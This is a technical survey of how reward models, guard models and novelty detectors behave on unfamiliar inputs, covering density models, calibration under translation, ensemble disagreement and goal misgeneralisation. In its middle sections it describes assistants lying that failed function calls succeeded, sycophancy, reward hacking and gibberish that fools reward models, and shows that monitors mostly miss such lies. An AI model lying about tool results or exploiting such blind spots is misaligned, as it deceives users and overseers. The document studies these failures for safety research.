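| Network | Weighted features only | Unweighted features only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
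| ResNet-50 | 0.365 | 0.681 | 0.699 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.782 |
| Hiera-H | 0.807 | 0.809 | 0.812 |

On the ResNet-50, the unweighted features contained information that the weighted features had mostly lost. On the two newer networks, choosing between weighted and unweighted features made almost no difference. Attenuation therefore seems to be serious in some networks and minor in others.

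A reward model with a linear output layer has a more extreme version of this loss. In a classifier, a feature that has no effect on one class's score may have a large effect on another's, but a reward model has only one output, r = w · h, where w is the layer's weight vector and h is the final hidden state. If h contains 4,096 numbers, it can change in 4,095 independent directions, all at right angles to w, without changing the reward. A trigger that uses only the reward, or the gap between two rewards, can't detect a vase represented entirely in those directions, but a detector that uses h can if it gives them enough weight.

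### Models of the raw input

One apparent solution is to bypass the reward model and learn the distribution of the images themselves. A density model estimates p(x), which is high for images that are common under the training distribution. It is not trained to recognise classes or predict preferences, so no such task leads it to treat a vase as irrelevant.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs often fails badly in practice. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) discuss models that give higher density to unfamiliar images than to images from the training distribution. They attribute this to errors in the models' density estimates. They also prove that no detector is guaranteed to beat chance without assumptions about which new distributions matter. For any detector, the new inputs could all come from the region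 it rates as most familiar, and it would then miss them.

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density model would have the wrong objective. Paplhám and colleagues showed that the best possible score is the ratio p(x | new) / p(x), which p(x) alone doesn't determine. In their one-dimensional example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density is the same at −2 and 2, so a detector based on it scores them as equally strange. A short calculation gives this detector an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that scores larger numbers as stranger reaches 92.1%, however poorly it fits the familiar data.

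The two explanations are compatible. In this example, using the true density is suboptimal but far better than chance, so the wrong objective alone doesn't explain why real models sometimes rank unfamiliar images as more familiar than training images. Estimation errors could account for that.

Normalizing flows transform an image in a way that can be reversed exactly, so they discard no information, but this is evidently not enough to make them good detectors. Li and colleagues trained flows of several sizes on photographs of celebrities and tested whether they could detect CIFAR-10 images. Beyond a certain point, flows that fitted the celebrity photographs better were worse at detection. Earlier work had found that flows mainly learn local correlations between pixels rather than what the picture shows.

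Diffusion models, a newer type of generative model, had similar trouble. Li and colleagues used a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet and scored each image by how well the model could remove added noise. This method detected plants and animals from iNaturalist as novel reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which the model could often reconstruct accurately despite never having trained on them. In the Adjacent benchmark, a diffusion model was also close to chance on faces, cars and dishes.

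Some researchers measure typicality instead of density, asking whether an input has the properties that most samples share. In a bell-shaped distribution with many dimensions, the centre has the highest density, but almost every sample lies far from it. A test based on distance from the centre would therefore flag the centre as strange, but a test based on the average of the coordinates would not. Li and colleagues conclude that typicality also depends on which properties one chooses to measure.

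They give another example of why full detail can be a disadvantage. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of dogs and cats, spread over 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. A model that learned the frequency of each breed would rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat, though both are familiar animals. To detect other species, it should ignore breeds and record only "dog" or "cat". A kitchen model that learns the frequency of every tea towel has the same problem, because it could score a rare towel as stranger than a vase. It would have to ignore the towels and still register the vase, but photographs of kitchens alone don't show which of the two the owner cares about.

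## Reward models on unfamiliar prompts and responses

A language reward model reads a prompt and a response, and either can be unfamiliar while the other is not. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested a DeBERTa model, which is small by current standards, on pairs of summaries that people had compared. The prompt was the text to be summarised, and the responses were the two summaries.

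### Translated summaries

The researchers machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, German and Spanish, one language at a time. Translation should not change which summary is better, so this is covariate shift. The table shows averages over the three languages.

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
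| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing gives 50%, so translating the responses cost the model about 30% of its advantage over chance. Translating the prompts cost it much less.

A rough calculation suggests that confidence fell less when the responses were translated than when the prompts were, even though accuracy fell more. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence is accuracy plus ECE. By this estimate, translating the responses lowered confidence only from 87% to 86%, while accuracy fell by almost seven points. Translating the prompts lowered confidence to 81%, although accuracy fell by only two points. An agent that asked when confidence was low would have asked more often about the translated prompts, which did little harm, and hardly more often about the translated responses.

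Poor translation may explain some of the lost accuracy, because it can make a good summary harder to tell from a bad one. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images, and found that one model's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.1% with weaker translation software.

### Random words

LeVine and colleagues also changed words at random to control how unfamiliar the text was. Each word had a set chance of being deleted, being replaced with a random word or having one inserted next to it. When that chance was 25%, a sentence about whether a relationship could be fixed gained the words "juryman" and "vasty" but was still mostly readable.

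Changing more of the words in the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy first and its confidence later. The model was therefore overconfident on near OOD responses but well calibrated on far OOD ones, even more so than on the original summaries. The results for translation resembled those for changing about 15% of the words.

The results for far OOD responses fit the reversion to a constant described earlier, which brings confidence close to 50%. Accuracy should also be close to 50%, since nobody could say which string is the better summary, and the researchers doubt that the original human preferences still apply to such text. Good calibration is therefore easy to achieve on these responses. The near OOD responses are the ones an agent would accept too readily.

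Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy and confidence fell less than the researchers expected. The model must have been judging the summaries largely without regard to the text they summarised. In the coffee robot example, the prompt corresponds to the kitchen, including the vase, and the response to a movement of the arm. A reward model that gave a quick sweep of the arm the same score whatever stood on the counter would look robust to unfamiliar prompts, but the robot would break the vase.

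### An energy score made from rewards

LeVine and colleagues then tried to detect the unfamiliar text. They adapted the energy score because it needs only the model's output, and users of a reward model may have no access to its features or training data. For a pair of responses with rewards r0 and r1, the score is

s = log(e^(r0) + e^(r1))

| What was translated | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 72.8% | 71.5% |
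| Prompts | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

(The paper's figures for each language give an average FPR@95 of 68.8% for prompts. The French figure, 60.88%, looks like a misprint for 68.88%, which would give the reported average.)

An agent with this trigger would miss most of the pairs in which only the prompt or only the responses were in another language. A simple language identifier would do far better. On the randomly altered text, the energy score still worked better than the model's confidence.

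The formula itself explains much of this weakness, by a derivation that LeVine and colleagues did not test. As noted earlier, the score is close to the higher of the two rewards, so a new response with a high predicted reward passes as familiar. Compare two pairs with the same gap:

| Rewards | Confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 73% | 5.31 |
| −2 and −3 | 73% | −1.69 |

Suppose the first pair contains a new kind of response that the model wrongly rates highly, and the second contains two poor answers to a familiar question. An agent that asks when the score is below 0 would accept the first pair and ask about the second.

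The AUROCs above 50% therefore imply that the model tended to give translated pairs lower rewards than English ones. The detector can catch novelty that lowers the reward, but an agent trained to maximise reward will look for novelty that raises it. Such novelty exists even for strong models. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a top-ranked reward model gave random strings an average of −3.4 and good answers 17.5, but scored some other gibberish far higher than the good answers. The energy score would therefore rate that gibberish as more familiar than the good answers.

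A second derivation concerns the level of the rewards, which pairwise training does not determine. Adding 7 to both rewards in the second row of the table gives the first row, and raises the energy score from −1.69 to 5.31 without changing the loss. Because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, the constant could even differ from prompt to prompt, so the level need not measure familiarity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly warns that a single reward has no probabilistic meaning without a further calibration step.

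Developers can constrain the level of the rewards. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, describes a penalty that pulls the two rewards in each training pair towards a sum of zero. But if the penalty worked perfectly, a pair with gap g would have rewards of g/2 and −g/2, and the energy score would be log(e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2)). This depends only on the size of the gap, so the energy score would rank pairs exactly as confidence does and lose the extra information that was supposed to make it better.

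A reward model's features may reveal problems that its rewards don't show. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to compress its features, keeping mainly what predicts preferences. This compression might have hidden responses that exploited the model's errors, but they still stood out as outliers by Mahalanobis distance. However, GPT-4 had identified those responses by looking for common patterns of exploitation, so the result is weaker evidence about patterns nobody has listed.

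### Lying about a failed function call

A guard model, a close relative of a reward model, is a language model trained on labelled conversations to estimate the probability that a new conversation is unsafe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests how such models handle misbehaviour unlike any in their training data. Released guard models have trained on so many safety examples that it is hard to find kinds of misbehaviour that are new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven known kinds of misbehaviour, and used those seven as tests. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

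One test concerns assistants that can call functions, for instance to add an item to a to-do list. In the training data, the calls always succeeded and the conversations were labelled safe. In the test, the call fails or the function doesn't exist, and the assistant tells the user that all went well. The training data contained no information about failed calls, just as the coffee robot's data contained none about vases, but in this case almost everyone would agree that the lie is bad.

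The researchers combined the guard model with two novelty detectors. One used perplexity, which is higher when a language model trained on the safe conversations gives the words lower probabilities on average. The other used the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's features for a conversation and its features for safe conversations. They set every threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the percentage of conversations in several test sets that monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, flagged. In the last column, a lower number is better.

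| Monitor | Familiar misbehaviour | Failed function call | Extreme sycophancy | Average of seven new kinds | Harmless, in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 90.8% | 0.6% | 49.9% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 91.1% | 0.1% | 58.6% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 91.3% | 2.7% | 53.8% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 91.1% | 0.7% | 59.9% | 45.7% | 97.8% |

Adding the Mahalanobis detector raised average recall, the share of misbehaving conversations flagged, from 39% to 45%. But the guard model flagged 0.6% of the lies about failed calls, compared with 1% of ordinary safe conversations, and the best of these detectors raised the 0.6% to only 2.7%.

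Sycophancy, in which the assistant flatters users and endorses whatever they believe, was easier to detect. Even so, the Mahalanobis detector added only four points to the guard model's recall, and it flagged nearly every harmless conversation that the researchers had translated into Swahili. Translation changes almost every word, but the lie about the function call may change only whether one ordinary sentence is true. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity has trouble detecting such lies for this reason. Averaging over a long conversation hides a few unlikely words, while flattery makes the wording less predictable throughout.

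The false alarms were easy to fix. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, it flagged 7.6% of the remaining ones, and average recall on misbehaviour stayed at 44.8%. An agent that asks questions might therefore need only 20 answers to stop most of its needless questions about Swahili. But every other harmless novelty would need its own examples, and if a lie doesn't prompt a question, the agent gets no answer to learn from.

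Feng and colleagues plotted the two main directions of variation in the features of a guard model with 32 billion parameters. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic conversations lay along the same line, and the researchers suggest that the network had collapsed distinctions that didn't matter in training. That supports the third premise of the argument about missed questions. But the conversations about function calls lay well away from the line, and the combined monitor still caught only 3.6% of the lies about failed calls. The features of those conversations were different, but the score didn't reflect the difference well. One likely reason is that the researchers limited the detector's weight to the most it could have without reducing recall on familiar misbehaviour.

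Another comparison counts against the third premise. Mahalanobis distance worked better on the guard model's features than on the original language model's, with average recall of 44.8% against 39.4%. Training on safety labels may have discarded some information, but it made the remaining information easier for this detector to use.

Larger guard models did not solve the failed-call problem. The researchers trained six, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and none flagged more than 0.9% of the failed-call conversations. Size did more for average recall, which rose in the Qwen2.5 family from 29% for the smallest guard model to 36% for the largest. However, the smallest one reached 37% when combined with both detectors.

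More varied training data also helped unevenly. When the researchers trained the smallest Gemma model on examples of assistants concealing their use of tools, its recall on failed calls rose from 0.1% to 16.7%. When they trained it on all six of the other kinds of misbehaviour, recall was only 8%.

### Larger models since 2023

Newer reward models only partly follow the pattern that LeVine and colleagues found in 2023. Their accuracy still falls on unfamiliar text, and their confidence often doesn't fall enough to match. But unfamiliar prompts can now hurt performance as much as unfamiliar responses, and some recent models are much better calibrated.

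Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered a standard test for reward models in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. They evaluated ten models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy before and after four of the changes for three of the models.

| Change | Skywork, 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork Critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted from each text | 91% → 89% | 88% → 86% | 92% → 90% |
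| Prompt and responses paraphrased | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Prompt written in a simple code | 91% → 66% | 92% → 68% | 95% → 86% |

The look-alike letters are almost invisible to a person, yet they lowered all three models' accuracy to near chance. Some of the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing may be legitimate, because a language model rewrote both responses and may have made them closer in quality.

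In the last row, only the prompt changed. It was written in a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and it explained the cipher. If these models had ignored prompts, their accuracy would have stayed the same, but one 8-billion-parameter model fell from 92% to 28%, far below chance. The different test material probably explains much of the contrast with 2023. A clumsy summary is easy to recognize whatever text it is paired with, but whether a refusal or a piece of code is a good response depends on what the user asked for.

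*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reproduced large drops with reward models built on two other language model families, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. Robustness also depends on how a model computes its reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared the usual design, which scores the final hidden state, with one that derives the reward from the probabilities a language model gives to the words of a response. Both were 97% accurate on familiar maths problems, but when the wording changed, the usual design reached 99% and the other fell to 52%.

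Training can reduce the brittleness. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. On difficult conversations, this cut its average accuracy loss across all the changes from 16.6 points to 8.7. The loss also shrank for changes unlike paraphrasing, but accuracy on the unaltered conversations fell by about four points.

These studies mainly measured accuracy. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the 2023 translation test for measuring confidence. It covers 25 decision models with 26 to 57 billion parameters. A decision model gives a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a request is harmful, and other software acts if the probability is high enough. People use these models with the same kind of threshold as a query trigger, though they are not reward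 models trained on preferences.

Every model was less accurate in each of 13 other languages than in English. On average, accuracy fell by 3.5 points and confidence by 1.8. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and confidence by 5. In French, German and Spanish, accuracy fell by just under two points. It fell by almost seven when LeVine and colleagues translated responses into those languages, but the tasks differ, so this is only a loose comparison.

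Du and colleagues set each model's threshold so that 95% of the English answers it accepted were correct. With the same thresholds in Tamil, 90% of the accepted answers were correct, so the error rate doubled. Restoring 95% would have meant accepting only 60% of the Tamil answers, compared with 85% in English. An agent that used such a threshold as its trigger would then have to ask a person about 40% of Tamil questions, rather than the 15% it would ask about in English.

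The models could still identify the topic of a translated text, but they were much worse at judging what it implied or whether it was toxic. Those last two judgements are closer to what a reward model does. On safety questions in Swahili, accuracy fell by almost 12 points more than confidence did.

The averages probably understate the problem. In all 23 comparisons on identical questions, the models were more accurate when a language model had translated the text than when a person had. A weak translation can make a reward model look worse than it is, while a fluent one that stays close to the English can make it look better. This also limits what we can conclude from the encouraging result in *CroCo* (2026), where an 8-billion-parameter reward model beat published baselines on a benchmark translated into 23 languages.

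Process reward models, which estimate at each step of a solution how likely it is to end in the right answer, are also overconfident on somewhat unfamiliar inputs. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that these models consistently overestimated the chance of success. The error was greater on harder problems and when a weaker language model had written the solution. Further training to correct the estimates removed most of the bias.

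Other recent results look better than those of 2023. In *RewardUQ*, models with up to 32 billion parameters mostly had an ECE below 10% on a standard test, although the researchers had chosen settings that kept it below 5% on validation data. The paper also attributes the smaller gains from its larger models to overconfidence. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE below 3%, but only after adjusting the confidence scale on half of the test data and measuring on the other half. This result shows good calibration on familiar material but doesn't test calibration on unfamiliar material.

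*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) provides stronger evidence against the 2023 pattern. The study trained a small language model for 100 steps, using rewards from a judge calibrated beforehand on other answers. The language model's answers changed as it learned, the kind of shift an agent produces by pursuing reward. Throughout training, the average reward stayed four to six points below the true share of correct answers, so the judge was slightly cautious on average. However, every question had an answer key, and what counted as correct didn't change during training. The study therefore didn't test novelty like a vase on the counter, which changes what counts as a good action and isn't covered by any answer key.

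## Disagreement between reward models as a signal to ask

An agent can also ask when the reward models in an ensemble disagree about a score. Developers usually give each model different random starting weights or a different random sample of the comparisons, so that the models' scores may differ by chance where the comparisons don't determine the score.

### From a spread of scores to a question

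The usual measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the K members' scores:

u(x) = √( Σ_k (r_k(x) − r̄(x))² / (K − 1) )

Here r_k(x) is the score from member k and r̄(x) is the average. The familiarity score is −u(x), so the agent asks when u(x) rises above some limit.

Suppose the limit on the spread is 1, and three models score a state in which the coffee robot has broken a vase. If the scores are 4, −6 and 1, the spread is 5.1 and the robot asks. If they are 4, 4.1 and 3.9, the spread is 0.1 and the robot carries on, even though none of the models was trained on examples with vases. As in the earlier example, all three may have started with almost no weight on broken vases, so their agreement is not evidence of what the owner wants.

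The scores also need a common zero point, which training on comparisons doesn't provide. Three models that agree on every comparison could still score a familiar kitchen 4, 14 and −6, and the robot would keep asking about it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this with the penalty described earlier, which keeps each pair's rewards centred near zero. Another solution is to measure how much the models disagree about the difference in score between two options, because any constant a model adds to all its scores cancels out.

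Researchers first used reward ensembles to choose which comparisons to show people. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare the pairs of video clips on which the ensemble members' predictions varied most. On some tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tried ensembles of language reward models and found no advantage over random choice. They suspected that the members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained model.

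A developer who chooses comparisons this way has already decided to ask something, so a bad choice wastes one question. But an agent that uses disagreement to decide whether to ask at all can fail to ask when it should.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Disagreement is useful because it can separate doubt that more data would resolve from doubt that would remain. Li and colleagues give the standard formula:

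H(E[p(y | x, Θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, Θ))] + I(Y; Θ)

Θ stands for the model's weights, which differ between members, and E averages over the members. The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, the doubt that would remain on average if we knew which member is right. The second is epistemic uncertainty, the information we would gain about the answer by learning which member is right.

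The table applies the formula to the choice between the quick route through the vase and the careful route around it. As before, the quick route leads by 2 + c points, where c is the reward for breaking the vase.

| Case | Members' probabilities for the quick route | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are evenly split on a familiar choice | 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 | 0 |
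| Members have c = 0, −2 and −4 | 88%, 50%, 12% | 1.00 bit | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| All members have c = 0 | 88%, 88%, 88% | 0.53 bits | 0.53 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is 50% in the first two rows, so a trigger based on confidence treats them the same way. A trigger based on epistemic uncertainty fires only in the second row, where an answer would help most. In the third row, the formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, as if no further data could reduce it, even though a single answer from the owner might change the prediction completely.

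### What happens as the training data grow

Li and colleagues argue against using epistemic uncertainty to detect new inputs, because it measures uncertainty about the model's weights. Many researchers consider it the principled basis for detection, since it should increase away from the training data. But with unlimited data from the training distribution, no uncertainty about the weights would remain. Epistemic uncertainty would then be zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones, so it could not detect them.

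They illustrated the argument with a Bayesian last layer like the one Kristiadi and colleagues used. They trained the layer to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart, using features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. As the training set grew, the distribution over the layer's weights narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary network with a single set of weights. They present this result in plots without detection scores, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

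Some of this loss is desirable for an agent that asks questions. A robot that has worked at counters of many colours should stop being uncertain about colour, even if it has never seen that shade of purple.

More data doesn't always remove uncertainty about the vase either. In the two-term reward, comparisons at clear counters contain no information about c, so an exact Bayesian calculation leaves c with the prior distribution the designer assumed before training. Suppose this prior is a bell curve centred on zero. By the earlier approximation for averaged confidence, a standard deviation of 10 gives the quick route 58% confidence, whether the robot has seen ten comparisons or a million. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives 88%, so the designer's prior determines whether the robot asks.

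This calculation assumes that the network has a separate feature for broken vases. If the network treats a vase like the jars that never mattered in training, more data of that kind would make it more certain of the wrong answer, as Li and colleagues' argument implies.

### Ensembles of language reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether an ensemble works better when its members are pretrained separately. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for every task and size. From these they built ensembles of five whose members differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning.

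One use of the ensembles was best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected response to an ordinary one from the same language model. Each ensemble scored a response by averaging the scores of its 3-billion-parameter members.

| Reward model | Summaries of Reddit posts, best of 64 | Helpful replies, best of 32 |
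|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Ensemble, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The larger reward model had trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it might share their errors. A separate language model, PaLM 2, also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single models on both tasks. In its judgments, different pretraining gave a significant advantage on summaries but not on helpful replies.

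The reward models disagreed on unfamiliar responses, as they must if disagreement is to signal when to ask. On ordinary test comparisons, the 25 models of each size had almost the same accuracy. But when two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one only 26% of the time if their pretraining differed and 43% if it didn't. The reward models also agreed less on how to rank responses as a language model was trained against one of them.

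Penalising disagreement between reward models added little to simply averaging their scores. For summaries, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean score changed the win rate from 90.0% to 89.5% with the largest models, and from 72.1% to 73.1% with the smallest. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test asking a person when the models disagreed, but if disagreement reliably marked bad responses, the penalty should have helped more.

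Members of the ensembles also shared errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists, so the comparisons gave no obvious reason to favour lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the replies were lists. The same happened with three of its five members when used alone. The other two presumably favoured lists less, so a disagreement trigger might have caught some of these replies.

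On the other tasks, the ensemble members made the same mistakes. Summaries grew much longer when any single member supplied the reward, and they doubled in length when the ensemble did. When the reward was for factual accuracy, every member led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which avoid mistakes by omitting information. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

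### A shared error does not average out

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that enlarging an ensemble can't correct a shared bias. The theorem treats the members as independent draws from one training process, with bounded rewards. The language model maximises their average reward, minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. As the number of members n grows, the true reward it earns approaches what it would earn by optimising the expected reward of the training process, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This limit is the best possible result under that penalty if the expected reward equals the true reward, but if the expected reward is biased, it is the result of optimising the biased reward.

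The theorem concerns averaging, but a short derivation extends the point to disagreement. Write each member's score as

r_k(x) = r*(x) + b(x) + e_k(x)

where r* is the true reward, b is the error that all members share and e_k is the error peculiar to member k. The difference between two members' scores is e_j − e_k. The shared error cancels, so no measure of disagreement between scores responds to it directly, however many members the ensemble has.

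Suppose the owner loves the vase and the true reward for breaking it is −6. The scores of 4, 4.1 and 3.9 are then all about 10 too high, although their spread is only 0.1. Adding a hundred more reward models from the same training process would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Agents can also use disagreement without asking anyone, by giving less weight to rewards they are unsure of. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action as

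J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here μ and σ_m are the mean and standard deviation of five estimates of the total future reward, σ_h is the standard deviation of three simulated annotators' reward ratings, and λ, α and β set the strength of the discount.

The main test was a 10 × 10 grid in which the goal gave a reward of 10 and three trap squares each gave a deceptive reward of 4. During the last 100 training episodes, a standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times and the discounting agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer.

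But the simulation had marked the traps in advance. According to the paper's appendix, one annotator's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, while the other two annotators' ratings had the same noise on every square. From these figures, the typical spread between the three is about 0.6 on a trap and 0.2 on any other square. The coffee robot could get a similar warning only if several people had already rated broken vases and disagreed, and then the vase would not be new.

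A further comparison shows how much the agent's own ensemble of estimates contributed. The agent hit traps 16.2 times without any discounting, 9 times when it discounted only by the annotators' disagreement, 4 times when it discounted only by the ensemble's disagreement, and about zero times when it used both. The drop to 4 is good evidence that an ensemble can help without annotators who mark the traps. But the ensemble's estimates came from repeated experience in the grid, and Singha notes that their disagreement tends to fade as the agent becomes familiar with a state. A robot can't learn what a vase is worth by breaking it repeatedly, and if the reward it observes is wrong, practice may only make its estimates agree on the wrong value.

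The formula also has the wrong effect on actions with negative values. If μ is −4 and the denominator is 2, the score becomes −2, so disagreement makes a bad action look better. Some of the reported results also need checking. The paper gives a gap of 3.2 between the discounting agent's observed and true returns, but the returns, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

Singha suggests that an agent could instead decline to act when uncertainty is large compared with the size of the estimated value. Under that rule, a disagreement of 2 might stop the agent when the estimated value is 4 but not when it is 20. The agent would ask less often when predicted rewards are high, even though maximising reward draws it to states whose rewards the model overestimates.

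### Disagreement close to the training data

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, measured disagreement in a setting where caution seemed to backfire. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model on human preferences, each under stronger pressure than the last to stay close to the original model. They then trained each version further on maths problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and tracked how many answers were correct. They measured damage by adding up the amounts by which reward outgrew accuracy, with both taken relative to their starting values.

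| Pressure to stay close | Damage | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

More conservative training was followed by more damage and more disagreement between the reward models. Yet the most conservative version's responses were closer to the reward models' training data, with an average cosine distance in feature space of about 0.163, compared with 0.175 for the least conservative. If this pattern holds, disagreement can be used to find problems that a distance-based detector would miss. But between the second and third versions, damage more than tripled while disagreement rose by only 3%, a rise that would be hard to detect with a threshold.

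The evidence is thin, covering only three settings and one family of models. The damage measure is also fragile because it divides by the starting values. In one run, the gap between relative reward and relative accuracy reached −3 million, probably because the starting accuracy was zero. In their conclusion, Sahoo and colleagues attribute the damage to responses that moved away from the reward models' training data, but their own distance measurements contradict this. They also didn't use disagreement to trigger questions, so the experiment can't show whether asking would have prevented the damage.

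### When the members disagree about a vase

Disagreement reveals reward-relevant novelty when the members represent the new feature and value it differently. If no member's features distinguish a counter with a vase from a clear one, the members disagree equally about both. If they all represent the vase but give it nearly the same value, they disagree little. If they valued breaking the vase at −10, 0 and +10, the quick route's lead would be −8, 2 and 12, and the robot would ask because of this disagreement.

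Common ways of making an ensemble diverse may not produce such differences. Training each member on a different random sample of the owner's comparisons doesn't help, since no sample contains a vase. Different starting weights help only if they differ enough on the features whose weights training doesn't change. Different pretraining could help more, but members pretrained on similar text may all learn that people dislike broken vases. They would then agree on a low score, which suits most owners but not one who would be glad to be rid of the vase. A designer could instead deliberately choose reward models that differ on untested features.

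Large random differences between ensemble members also lead to unnecessary questions, because they affect irrelevant features as well. If the members started with very different weights for both vases and the colour purple, the robot would ask about both. One answer might settle whether purple counters matter, but the robot would still have to ask about wallpaper, tea towels and anything else that the members valued differently by chance.

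## Agents that could ask for help in a video game

Most of the experiments so far scored detectors on fixed collections of pictures or text. Researchers have also let agents ask for help while playing a video game, and recorded when they asked.

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past gaps, walls and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so their layouts vary. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ended the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the right end, still jumping and dodging competently.

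They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Their formal definition has two conditions. The agent earns little reward in the new environment, and its behaviour there, τ, satisfies on average

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Here p_agent is the probability of that behaviour averaged over agents that each pursue some reward, and p_device is its probability averaged over policies that nobody optimised for anything. A policy is the rule or network that chooses an agent's actions. An agent that stumbled into the first pit would earn little reward, and its behaviour wouldn't look like the pursuit of a goal.

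### Two goals that fit the training levels

The training levels fit both "get the coin" and "go right", just as the clear counters fit any value for the vase. But unlike the vase, which never appeared in training, the coin was in every training level, so it is less obvious why an agent would ignore it.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one. A linear model that predicts reward from two features gives a simple illustration. The wall is large on the screen, so let its feature have size 1, and let the much smaller coin have a feature of size 0.1. Since the two always appear together at the end of a training level, training requires only that

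0.1a + b = 10

where a and b are the weights on the coin and the wall. Gradient descent from zero changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature, and ends with a = 0.99 and b = 9.9. The model then predicts a reward of 9.9 for a wall without a coin and 0.1 for a coin without a wall.

Training on a few levels that separate the two goals can prevent this failure. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more often when 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere. The ACE agent in *CoinRun* (2023) also learned the intended goal, after further training on the test levels without reward information.

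Other tasks needed more variety. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to go to the corner. It kept relying on location until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which is a mistake only if the designer wanted it to follow shape rather than color.

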